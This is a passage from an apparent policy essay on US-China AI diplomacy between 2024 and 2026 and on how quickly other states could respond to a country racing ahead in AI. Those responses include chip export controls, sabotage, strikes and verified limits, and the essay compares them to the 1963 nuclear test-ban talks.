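The least dangerous way to restrain a leader would be an agreement it accepted. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Talks under President Trump began slowly. He and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first talks would take place in September.

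At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China formally established their dialogue on AI. According to China's account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and the next exchange is scheduled for November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they didn't make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

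When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

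None of the announced terms limits computing power, training runs or automated AI research, and none provides for inspections. A country could keep a human in charge of every military decision and still dominate other countries. The incident channel might prevent a war over a misunderstanding, which would be valuable if states start sabotaging each other's AI, but it doesn't restrain a leader. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

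Real limits would also need verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a complete ban, but in ten days that summer they negotiated a ban on all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An AI agreement might similarly start with large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out software research, but that would miss much of what matters in an intelligence explosion.

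### How long each response would take

The table gives rough estimates of how quickly other states could act.

| Response | Time to prepare or agree | Time to take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop deliveries of chips and memory | Weeks if the main suppliers already agree, otherwise many months | Months, and existing chips keep working |
| Stop deliveries of EUV machines | The same | A year or more |
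| Coordinate controls across a coalition | About a year | Months to years |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | Months to years | Days, but the leader might recover within months |
| Missile strikes on data centres | Days to weeks, since the weapons exist | Hours, with rebuilding taking a year or two |
| Nuclear deterrence | In place for nine countries, a decade or more for a new submarine force | Immediate, but only against an attack |
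| Limits on AI with inspections | Years | Months, once inspectors have access |

The estimate for a coalition is based on a favourable case, the controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, 11 months after the American rules. The case is favourable because these were close allies acting together against a country they already distrusted. It would be much harder for them to act against the United States.

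All of these responses could matter if dominance takes a decade, as it typically does in Sytsma's simulations when AI technology reinforces itself. Waiting would still be risky, because strong measures in those simulations rarely stopped an intelligence explosion once the leader was five times as rich. If only the American economy doubled every year, the rest of the world would have 1.6 years to respond. Suppliers and saboteurs could still act, but a new coalition or treaty would probably come too late. If the economy doubled every month, the rest of the world would have six or seven weeks, and only measures already in place would help.

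Rivals would also lose time before they knew they had to respond. If a leader fully automated its AI research and kept this secret for six months, and its rivals then needed 11 months to coordinate, their controls would take effect 17 months after the automation. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, the leader's software would then be improving ten times as fast as today.
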